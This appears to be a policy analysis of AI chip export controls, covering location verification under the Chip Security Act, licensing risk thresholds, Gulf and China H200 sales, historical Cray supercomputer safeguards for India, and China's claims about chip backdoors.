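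Earlier checks can also help officials judge a buyer's next application. Suppose 15 percent of new buyers are fronts for smugglers, four in five fronts would divert their first shipment, and honest buyers always pass eventually. Out of 1,000 new buyers, the 850 honest ones and the 30 fronts that did not divert would pass. A buyer that passed would have a 3.4 percent chance of being a front, below the 10 percent threshold.

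The first shipment would carry a 12 percent risk of diversion, so BIS would have to keep it small enough that losing it would be tolerable. A patient smuggler could also behave well until it received an order worth stealing, so BIS would have to increase later shipments gradually.

### Where the model fails

L depends on the size of the order. A few dozen smuggled chips help a university laboratory, while tens of thousands could train a leading model, so the harm may grow faster than the number of chips. If an order of n thousand chips has a benefit of n and a harm of n², the threshold for p is n / n², or 1 / n. BIS could then accept a 10 percent risk on 10,000 chips, but only 5 percent on 20,000 and 2 percent on 50,000. Checks that brought p down to 0.05 would therefore justify a sale of at most 20,000 chips.

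Nobody knows the real curve, but if it has roughly this shape, the deal should include a cap on quantity as well as the location check. BIS could also release a large order in instalments, each only after the chips in the previous one had responded to the location check, so that it risked losing one instalment instead of the whole order. Lost chips could still accumulate across buyers, because fifty buyers that each lost 500 chips would together supply a Chinese developer with 25,000.

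Officials don't know p either. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If exporters had shipped a million controlled chips that year to the countries smugglers use, the average p would be 0.01 if 10,000 were diverted and 0.3 if 300,000 were. The lower figure would justify approving almost every applicant, and the higher one refusing almost all of them. Even a reliable average would be a poor guide to a particular applicant's p.

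A few years of location checks would give BIS a much better estimate of p, which might be the checks' greatest value. At first, though, the checks could lead to more refusals. If BIS went from catching a tenth of all diversion to catching half, officials would see five times as many cases even if smuggling had not increased, and could easily conclude that the problem was getting worse.

Officials also have a personal reason to refuse licences, because a leak can lead to a congressional hearing, while few people hear about an honest buyer whom BIS refused. If an official received credit for only a fifth of a sale's benefit but blame for all of its harm, the official's personal threshold would be 0.02, and checks that lowered p to 0.05 would not be enough. Checks also make leaks easier to trace to whoever signed the licence. A relaxation rule would help, because an official who applied a published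 test would be less exposed to blame than one who used discretion. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act contains no such rule.

Finally, the model assumes that no harm follows when a licence is refused. Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot sell to China. If Chinese developers already smuggle or rent such chips, some of the harm that BIS hopes to prevent by refusing a sale will happen anyway.

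### The "trusted trade" argument

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that location checks would let the United States sell more chips with less smuggling. Kit Conklin, a senior vice president at Exiger, which sells supply-chain screening, makes the fullest version of this argument in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, where he calls for a programme of "trusted trade". He says policymakers think they have to choose between broad restrictions that hurt honest buyers and smuggling that threatens national security, and that location checks would give them a third option. Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

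There is good evidence that present enforcement is failing. Conklin notes that end-use inspections have historically covered less than 1 percent of goods. He also claims that half of the GPUs shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 ended up in China, but does not give a source for the figure. If it were right, the trusted-trade argument would be harder to sustain, because with p at 0.5, location checks would have to prevent four-fifths of diversion to bring it down to the illustrative threshold of 0.1.

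**Location checks would reveal diversion.** Conklin describes an exporter notifying BIS when a chip shows up outside its authorized destination. A smuggler would more probably keep the chip offline, so BIS would receive no location data and would have to investigate. He accepts that BIS would need dedicated staff to follow up suspicious results among millions of daily data points. Without them, buyers would soon learn that a missing chip had no consequences, and the deterrent would fade.

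Conklin writes that location data "alone cannot fully determine end use", so a chip in the right country could still be in the wrong hands. He wants BIS to look as well at who owns and runs a data centre, at known diversion patterns, and at which foreign companies use its chips remotely. This is sensible, but it asks more of buyers, because one that had agreed to answer location pings would now have to disclose its customers too. Conklin suggests that a third party could act as a monitor alongside BIS and the chip company, which might reassure buyers if they had some say in choosing it.

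Refused buyers may turn to Chinese chips, and this becomes more likely as Chinese production grows. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that broad restrictions drive demand for Chinese alternatives. But it also puts the annual output of Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, at only 200,000 AI chips, against an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20s. Huawei cannot supply its home market, so it is not yet much of an alternative for a data centre in Jakarta, for example. Refusing buyers may therefore send few customers to Chinese suppliers now but many more later.

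**Washington will allow more chip exports once it can see where the chips are.** The Action Fund says that with location verification, American companies "can export more chips". The Foundation for American Innovation calls the Act essential to spreading American AI technology around the world. AI Frontiers more cautiously suggests that location checks could help sales to AI "swing states", countries on good terms with both the United States and China, if the checks eased American worries about smuggling.

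This last premise is the weakest, because it is a prediction about American policy and recent policy has mostly gone the other way. In November 2026, for example, Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for many foreign cloud companies, yet Malaysia and four other countries came under new licence requirements that same month.

The review criteria for the five countries also give little reason to expect that verification would win approval. According to The National Law Review, BIS will consider American national security and foreign policy, how effective each country's export controls are, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could still take a buyer's record into account. But a Malaysian company might be refused a licence because of its government's failures, even if the company's chips had answered every ping. BIS appears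 to put more trust in who owns a data centre than in evidence of where the chips are, since an American-owned data centre next door would need no licence if the exporter filed monthly reports.

### Third countries and China

A Chinese company can benefit from a chip in a third country in two main ways. Somebody can move the chip to China, or the data centre can rent the company access to it. The condition that chips must not leave Malaysia addresses the first, and delay-based verification can test it quite directly. The remote-access rule sets a numerical limit on rentals, which an auditor can check against the data centre's records. A licence for a sale to Malaysia can therefore rely mainly on the location condition, with a customer audit to cover rentals.

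The same condition cannot support a sale into China. A licensed H200 in Shanghai is already where it is supposed to be, and it would pass a location check every day even if the Chinese army were using it. The conditions have to concern something else:

- **The user.** The seller can ask who will use the chips and check who owns those companies. After delivery, an auditor would need customer records that the buyer or the Chinese government might refuse to hand over.
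- **The use.** A ban on military work requires some way of seeing what the chips compute. The technology for reporting this reliably across thousands of chips does not yet exist.
- **The site.** A landmark server beside the declared data centre could show that the chips were still there, but somebody would have to keep that server secure inside China. American inspectors would need China's permission to visit.
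- **The quantity.** The seller can count chips as it ships them, without any help from China.

Quantity is the easiest of these to verify, but a cap limits the harm from misuse without making misuse less likely. A government that allows sales to China under a cap is in effect accepting that it won't know what happens to the chips, and choosing how many it could tolerate being misused.

Three recent American programmes put some of these conditions into practice, and they also show that verification is only one route to approval. In the model, BIS would approve the buyer with p = 0.15, without becoming more confident in it, if B rose from 1 to 1.6, for example because the buyer promised to invest in the United States, or if officials lowered their estimate of L from 10 to 6.

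### Validated data centres

The programme closest to trusted trade began in October 2024, when BIS extended its validated end-user scheme to data centres. Data centres that BIS had approved in advance could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. They could be in any country for which the chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

To apply under the notice in the Federal Register (2024), a data centre had to list its current and potential customers, disclose its links to any organization on American restricted lists, and describe its guards, cybersecurity, network and suppliers. It also had to say how much computing power each type of use would need. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would then examine its record and ability to comply.

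Approved companies had to accept on-site reviews by American officials and report to BIS twice a year. They could move chips within the country only between their own approved sites. BIS could add conditions to suit the risk, such as a cap on the computing power supplied to companies from countries of concern. Together these terms covered location, users and, to some extent, use.

Besides evidence about the data centre, BIS would consider whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. It told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State departments. A well-run company could have failed to win approval solely because its country had poor relations with Washington.

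The data-centre programme never had a proper test. Three months after it started, the AI Diffusion Rule split it into two authorizations, one limiting where in the world a company could place its computing power and the other limiting how many chips it could receive in each country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule then abolished the programme. No approvals or sales volumes under it seem to have become public.

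Verification mattered more in this programme than in any other American scheme for selling AI chips. A change of administration and policy ended the programme, with no sign that validated buyers had misbehaved. That precedent is discouraging for a company deciding whether to pay for guards, audits and reports in return for easier access.

### Licences for the Gulf

Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to most of the Middle East before the Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq, BIS announced no change to those controls when it abandoned the rule. Sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) therefore depended on individual approvals.

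In May 2025 President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The UAE agreed to tighten its protections against diversion and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Microsoft, which runs its own data centres in the UAE, said that month that it had received licences for chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia model. These figures are for authorized sales and may differ from the number of chips delivered.

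The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not explain how anyone would check compliance. This makes it hard to judge how much the requirements lowered p. Deterrence could work well here even without frequent checks, because both companies' plans depend on buying several more generations of American chips.

Diplomacy and money probably secured the approvals, which came after a presidential visit and large investment promises, before the companies could have built up a record under the new terms. The safeguards may still have been necessary, since officials would have found it hard to defend selling Blackwell chips to G42 without conditions.

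### Terms for H200 sales to China

China had no reciprocal investment deal of this kind, but money played an even more obvious part. In late August 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said Washington had not published a regulation to implement its 15 percent share of H20 sales, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). This time BIS published formal terms, in a January 2026 rule covering chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Advanced Micro Devices' MI325X also falls within these limits.

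The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to support its application with certifications. The table shows the main ones and whether American officials could check them without China's cooperation.

| Condition | Evidence | Checkable without China? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip is no more powerful than stated | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | Yes |
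| US customers will not wait longer for chips | Exporter's data on supplies and factory capacity | Yes |
| Exports to China stay within half of US shipments | Exporter's shipment data | Yes |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use | Exporter's confirmation | No |
| The buyer keeps banned parties from using the chips remotely | Buyer's description of its screening, and a list of certain remote users | No |
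| Cloud providers do not pass trained models to undisclosed users | Exporter's verification, through the buyer if necessary | No |
| The site is physically secure | Exporter's description | No |

American officials can verify only the conditions that concern the American market or the chip before export. The conditions on the chip's use in China depend on what the buyer tells the exporter. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it does not require a location check or say how it would confirm anything inside a Chinese data centre.

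The certifications still have some value. A company that lies to BIS is breaking the law, and Nvidia has a great deal to lose. Investigators can also compare the list of remote users with later evidence. If they found a military laboratory using a cloud service whose owner had not disclosed it, BIS would have grounds to act. However, the certifications mainly deter the American exporter, which knows much less than the Chinese buyer about how the chips are used.

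The cap limits the total computing power of a product shipped to China to half the total shipped to American customers since it went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could sell China up to 500,000. The cap rises only when more H200s go to American customers, so it would almost stop rising once they had switched to newer chips. It is easy to check, but it has no direct connection to harm, because half of a very large number of chips is still enough to train leading models.

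The tariff explains why the laboratory must test H200 chips in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the simplest route to China would avoid the United States. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that eligible chips face a 25 percent tariff when they are imported into the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, but the government can tax the chips when they enter the country. The testing requirement therefore helps the government collect the tariff as well as verify the chips.

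The decision also followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, justified it differently, saying that controls should change with technology and that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. In the model, the fee and the commercial argument raised B, while the chip's age and the cap lowered L. None of this required officials to be more confident about what Chinese buyers would do.

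Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, but some 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had restricted imports. If those chips had gone through, that one licensed batch would have supplied about as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China over several years, based on Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

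Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from its licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That was about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping these products and gave no reason. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators after the scandal over Huang. Nobody has published evidence of whether the Chinese buyers kept to the licence conditions, so the episode provides little evidence about whether such conditions work.

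The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company can get a case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Singapore would probably be refused the same chips, even though American inspectors could visit Singapore far more easily.

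## Earlier computer sales made under safeguards

The United States has previously sold powerful computers under conditions that continued to apply after the sale. In 1987 it agreed to sell India a supercomputer for forecasting the monsoon, with limits on who could use it and for what. Ten years later, Congress told the Commerce Department to check every high-performance computer after American firms delivered it to any of 50 countries, including China and India. In both cases, the buyers' conduct had little visible effect on the terms Washington later offered them.

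### What India asked for and what it got

Supercomputers, the fastest computers of their time, were rare in the 1980s. According to the US State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, there were 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States. They could forecast the weather, but also help design nuclear weapons or track submarines.

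Japan, the only other manufacturer, agreed with the United States to put a "no access" clause in foreign sales, which barred users from countries proscribed by COCOM, the Western group that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. American officials also drafted similar rules for their own government's machines, including passwords, checks on visitors and monitoring of use. They thought Soviet-bloc scientists were unlikely to run military programs if they expected someone to notice. The National Science Foundation objected that there were too many remote terminals to secure them all.

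India was not on the proscribed list, but the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier and it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The Christian Science Monitor's December 1986 article *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that the United States and India had just reached a tentative agreement on safeguards after a year of deadlock. Washington had wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and Washington reportedly gave way on both points. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, but that machine would probably have come with an access clause too, because of Japan's agreement with Washington.

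The computer would have been very useful to India because it could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful machines needed more than 150 hours, by which time most of the forecast would have been out of date.

India wanted the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, but the US government would allow only the single-processor XMP-14. In late 1986 N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said that India would not pull older American technology out of "the garbage pit", but India eventually accepted the XMP-14. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the two governments signed the $20 million deal in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. India was the first Third World country cleared to buy an XMP-14.

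Officials signed a second agreement that day, with guidelines for future computer exports to India. K. Natwar Singh, a minister, described what India expected from it in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, titled *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). He said that the XMP-14 met India's needs and used the same processors as the larger model, and that the two governments would consult regularly so that American exports kept up with advancing technology and India's growing capability. He did not say what India would have to do to get better terms.

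### Who could use the machine

The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) put the XMP-14 into service on 25 March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, describes the conditions as strict and reports that the United States blocked the use of Crays in space and nuclear research and kept the machine under "direct US security" until 1994. It is unclear how this fits with the concessions the United States reportedly made in 1986. Perhaps Americans guarded the computer but did not operate it.

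At least one known case tested the access rule. Stuart Auerbach's Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993) cites a May 1992 Times of India report about aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. They could not get access, and the Indian press blamed "American highhandedness". Cray officials cited the incident as evidence that the safeguards worked.

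The incident supports Cray's claim, although it is only one case and Cray wanted to sell more computers. It also gives some support to the American sceptics, because defence engineers had tried to use a weather computer to develop missiles. An owner free to decide for itself might well have let them. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the machine, but no record of what it ran has been published.

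### The second Cray

India's compliance does not seem to have earned it easier terms on the next sale. In about 1990, Cray built a $10 million supercomputer, number 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep India from using it to develop nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up waiting in December 1992. In March 1993 the computer was still in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test spare parts. Cray could not find another buyer because the technology was 11 years old.

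Opponents of the sale had an argument that did not depend on how India had treated the first machine. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told Auerbach that the policy of making it hard for India to buy a Cray had proved right, because it had forced India to develop its own supercomputer. He thought India's ability to make a weaker product was no reason to sell it a stronger one. To someone worried mainly about India's weapons programme, good conduct at a weather centre was weak evidence of how an institute doing different work would behave.

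Washington had a similar argument over a computer proposed for China. A Cray spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that it would be highly secure and usable only for weather. A Pentagon official feared that the administration would rush the licence because Commerce Secretary Barbara Franklin wanted to bring gifts to Beijing.

### Did the restrictions create PARAM?

The United States sold India a Cray supercomputer, although the usual account is that India built its own supercomputers, called PARAM, because the United States refused to sell it one. Outlook India, for example, describes Cray as later courting a nation it had "spurned". The dates suggest that the long negotiations mattered more than any refusal.

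In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, L.M. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, attributes the programme to the delay in getting the weather Cray and a firm belief that India could develop the technology itself. India decided on the programme in 1987 and set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988, with about $12 million for three years. By then the US government had approved the XMP-14, but it was not yet in service. The Bangalore deal collapsed more than four years later, so its collapse cannot have been the original cause of the programme, although Auerbach's account connects the two.

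Vijay Bhatkar, who led C-DAC, recalled in an interview with the website CrazyEngineers that Rajiv Gandhi had asked how long an Indian supercomputer would take. Bhatkar replied that it would take less time than India had spent trying to import a Cray. He gave the interview many years later, but his recollection agrees with Patnaik's account.

C-DAC's engineers used parallel processing, connecting many ordinary processors so that they would not need a very fast one. They built a 64-processor prototype in about two years and delivered a 256-processor machine in August 1991, on time and within budget. Its theoretical peak was 1,000 million calculations per second, but in real applications it reached 100 to 200 million. The engineers developed everything themselves except the chips, which they imported.

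By 1993 PARAM had 14 buyers, according to Auerbach, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. It cost $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. He reports that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy, but he was probably comparing theoretical peaks, which made parallel machines look faster than they were in practice.

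Lisa Kjaer of Cray's Washington office said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. She was partly right, because the restrictions gave India a reason to build PARAM sooner and gave PARAM a home market. But Patnaik's second motive would have existed even if the US had sold India everything it wanted.

### The buyer came back

India kept buying American computers after it had built its own. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad, but Martin and Raghuram found that even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had developed its own parallel computers, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs. A former C-DAC engineer, who had since gone to work for Cray's parent company, said weather programs had given inexact results and unstable performance on PARAM. Bhatkar replied that the programs had been written for a Cray and that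 PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway.

The weather centre bought more Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017. In a later ranking in C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the country's two fastest systems were Crays, and C-DAC's own best machine was seventh. India had gained an alternative for some purposes, and perhaps some bargaining power, but it still depended on foreign supercomputers.

Some Indian scientists saw a risk in returning to Crays. C.K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, told Martin and Raghuram that institutes with Crays might neglect their own development, and that Washington could then refuse them the latest models again. A buyer that depends on the seller for each new generation has good reason to worry about such a refusal, even when the current terms are generous.

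American terms eased in the 1990s, but the evidence suggests this was due more to changes in technology and policy than to India's compliance. A Cray sales manager told Martin and Raghuram that the US government had relaxed its embargoes. In January 1996 the government raised its thresholds for all civilian buyers in India's group of countries. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes how the change affected an Israeli buyer that a Cray official called "known but not trusted". Computers below 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) no longer counted as supercomputers, so they no longer needed a security plan. The US could now approve the sale even though its officials would be unable to visit the machine.

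The Bangalore institute also eventually got an American supercomputer. US officials cited in *Made in America* (1998), a Washington Post opinion article critical of such sales, said Digital Equipment shipped it in 1996.

### Checking every machine after delivery

The 1996 rules let American firms sell computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to "tier 3" countries without a licence if the firm itself determined that the buyer was a civilian. Tier 3 was the 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns but were not under a near-total embargo. The following year it emerged that firms had shipped several such computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China.

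Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer in that range to a civilian in tier 3, and to get a licence if any reviewing agency objected within ten days. Commerce also had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country, whether or not it had needed a licence.

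The best account of the first year is a 1999 report on the act by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office. Commerce usually sent two agents abroad for two to three weeks, or used staff from American embassies. They recorded the computer's serial number and location, looked for upgrades, and asked who had remote access. They also considered whether the site was more heavily guarded than a commercial site should be.

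| Country | Computers exported, November 1997 to November 1998 | Checks completed | Share checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5 percent |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51 percent |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64 percent |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69 percent |
| Others | 55 | 20 | 36 percent |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27 percent |

Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but that total left out a check that found a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in breach of the rules. Commerce did not count that check as complete because it was still investigating. Including those two, about 2 percent of the computers checked had possibly been diverted. GAO did not name the country involved, but in its table of unfinished checks the two computers fall into a category with no entries for China or India.

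Even a completed check provided little information about how a computer was being used. In testimony the following year, GAO reported that Energy Department officials thought it was easy to hide what a computer was doing. Experts could examine its internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive. The government mostly relied on exporters to monitor whether buyers kept to their licence conditions.

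### What China allowed

China refused all checks on computers shipped before June 1998, citing its sovereignty. That month its trade ministry reached an arrangement with the Commerce Department, which GAO summarized as follows:

- American requests for a check were not binding.
- A Chinese ministry would conduct any check.
- American embassy and consulate staff could attend only if China invited them.
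- China decided when a check would happen, and whether it would happen at all.
- There would be no checks once a computer had been in China for six months.

Under these terms, China could have moved a computer before a check or waited for the six months to pass. A favourable result from a check in China would have been much weaker evidence than one from India, where American agents made the visits.

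The arrangement also came too late for most of the first year's sales. Of the 190 unchecked computers in China, 105 had arrived before it began, and another 82 had come without the Chinese end-user certificate needed for a check. Commerce did not make exporters obtain these certificates until February 1999. Congress had required Commerce to inspect the computers but had not made the buyer's consent a condition of the sale. The Chip Security Act's main requirement avoids part of this problem because a chip would need an approved mechanism before export, but inspections abroad would still depend on the host country.

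### Why the thresholds rose

The Clinton administration raised the tier 3 thresholds twice within a year. The figures below are in MTOPS, and some of the changes took effect six months after the announcement.

| Requirement | 1998 | Announced July 1999 | Announced February 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for a civilian buyer | 7,000 | 12,300 | 20,000 |
| Licence for a military buyer | 2,000 | 6,500 | 12,500 |
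| Notice to Commerce before a civilian sale | 2,000 | 6,500 | 12,500 |

The administration reasoned that computers below the new thresholds were becoming too widely available to control. It based the 1999 figures on machines with four or eight Intel Pentium processors that it expected on the market by July 2000. Buyers could also connect ordinary computers into a powerful cluster, much as C-DAC had done with PARAM.

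GAO agreed that computing power was spreading but could not confirm that these computers were uncontrollable. The government had no measurable test for whether a computer was "widely available", and most of the supply came from American companies. The administration acknowledged in its report that the newly decontrolled computers had important military uses, including aircraft design and anti-submarine warfare.

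Compliance does not seem to have affected the new thresholds, which were the same for China, with one check completed, as for India, with 20. Under the notification system, American agencies objected to 21 of 39 proposed sales to India (54 percent) between February 1998 and March 1999, compared with 59 of 503 to China (12 percent). The main reason was the sanctions that followed India's nuclear tests in May 1998, so an institute that had kept every condition on its last computer could still lose the next one because of its government's weapons policy. Four of the objections concerned Indian buyers that had previously received American computers without a licence.

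The checks became harder to justify as the thresholds rose. The July 1999 change left the inspection threshold at 2,000 MTOPS, so Commerce had to visit computers that exporters could sell without a licence or notification. Commerce complained that the visits diverted staff from investigations and would soon be impossible as computers became cheaper and faster. GAO replied that Commerce had offered no analysis of when that would happen. The Congressional Research Service (2003) describes bills in the following Congress to repeal the licensing, notification and inspection duties, but its later edition, for the 2005–2006 Congress, still discusses possible repeal.

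In 1998 GAO recommended that the government consider physically modifying exported computers so that buyers could not upgrade them beyond the permitted speed. This was an early proposal for what is now called a hardware-enabled mechanism. The Commerce and Defense departments never examined the idea.

### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

These cases suggest that good conduct alone may not lead to easier access. They are weaker evidence about how a rule for relaxing controls would work, because neither programme had one. India had only a promise of consultation, and the 1998 act offered buyers nothing for passing a check. A published rule might have changed how American officials treated India's record, although the nuclear tests would have made any such rule very hard to keep.

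Commerce's old methods look inadequate for the number of AI chips. American firms exported 390 computers to tier 3 in the act's first year, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 GPUs. At 104 checks a year, Commerce would need about 1,300 years to inspect them individually. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, since one visit can cover thousands of chips in the same building, but in 1998 Commerce could not keep up with a few hundred computers.

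Remote checks would greatly ease this problem, because a landmark server can challenge a chip every day for years, whereas China allowed inspections only in a computer's first six months. They would also reduce the need for travel, but they would still depend on China's consent, since it could forbid its data centres to answer. Like the 1998 visits, they would reveal little about how the hardware is used.

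The Indian case is a poor guide to smuggling because of the resale market. The XMP-14 was a single, well-known computer at a government weather centre, and its sale had taken more than a year of diplomacy. AI chips often go through distributors and can be sold in small batches. The two computers that went missing in the first year of the 1998 act are a closer parallel, because they also went through a distributor.

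India's approach of building its own computers would also be harder today. C-DAC got around the controls on supercomputers by building one from ordinary processors, which it could import. The controls on AI chips apply to the processors themselves, so a country that rejected American conditions would have to make its own chips or find another supplier.

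## How China and third countries have responded

China's government has warned companies against Nvidia's chips, but Chinese companies have kept trying to buy them. Malaysia and Singapore have promised to cooperate with the new American controls, though they had few alternatives. In both cases, official statements don't reliably indicate what buyers would do if they could choose freely.

### The summons over the H20

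On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington began allowing H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to discuss "backdoor" risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way past a device's security controls. Relying on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the regulator told the company to explain the risks and submit supporting material, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

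The regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and because unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already "mature". CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), a state-media report, linked the summons to Senator Cotton's bill and to Congressman Foster's remark that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology for tracking.

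This was reasonable evidence of what some American politicians wanted, but not of what the H20 could do. Cotton's bill was a proposal for future exports, and Foster was talking about tracking, which does not require being able to shut a chip down. The notice did not describe a test, a flaw or any chip that someone had tracked or disabled.

The summons was not a penalty, and the laws that Geopolitechs discusses cap fines for a company at just 500,000 yuan, or about $75,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater risk to Nvidia. The American memory-chip company Micron failed one in 2023, less than two months after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from Micron, and other Chinese companies became very cautious about the company.

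### State media and Nvidia's reply

The next day, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" called on the company to produce "convincing security proofs", according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust*. News organizations around the world attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. But China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the commentary never appeared in the printed paper. One of the paper's commentators posted it on WeChat, a messaging app, in a chatty style and with a video. The project's director, David Bandurski, interprets the post as an attempt to make Nvidia squirm, without the authority of a formal statement of the leadership's views.

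Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, went further than the regulator and claimed that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. It expanded on this in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also criticized American proposals for kill switches. The post argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip designed to let the government recover the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could allow tampering, and Nvidia argued that the government backdoor undermined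 users' confidence.

The post contrasts kill switches with "find my phone" features, which are optional and under the user's control. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

This is a good argument against remote disabling, but a much weaker one against a location check that cannot disable a chip. Nvidia has also moved away from its standard of user control by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's denial that its chips have a kill switch, because the software cannot switch off a GPU.

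Nvidia would find it hard to satisfy the demand for proof. It could let Chinese experts inspect its designs and firmware, but they might miss a hidden function, and a later update could add one.

### What Chinese companies bought

In the week of the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. The order suggests that Nvidia expected strong Chinese demand, although it does not show that customers had bought the chips.

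Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites unnamed people as saying that authorities sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks. The guidance was strongest against using H20s for government or national security work. Later in August, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, a new directive forced companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips over security concerns. Nvidia, which had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, stopped producing them.

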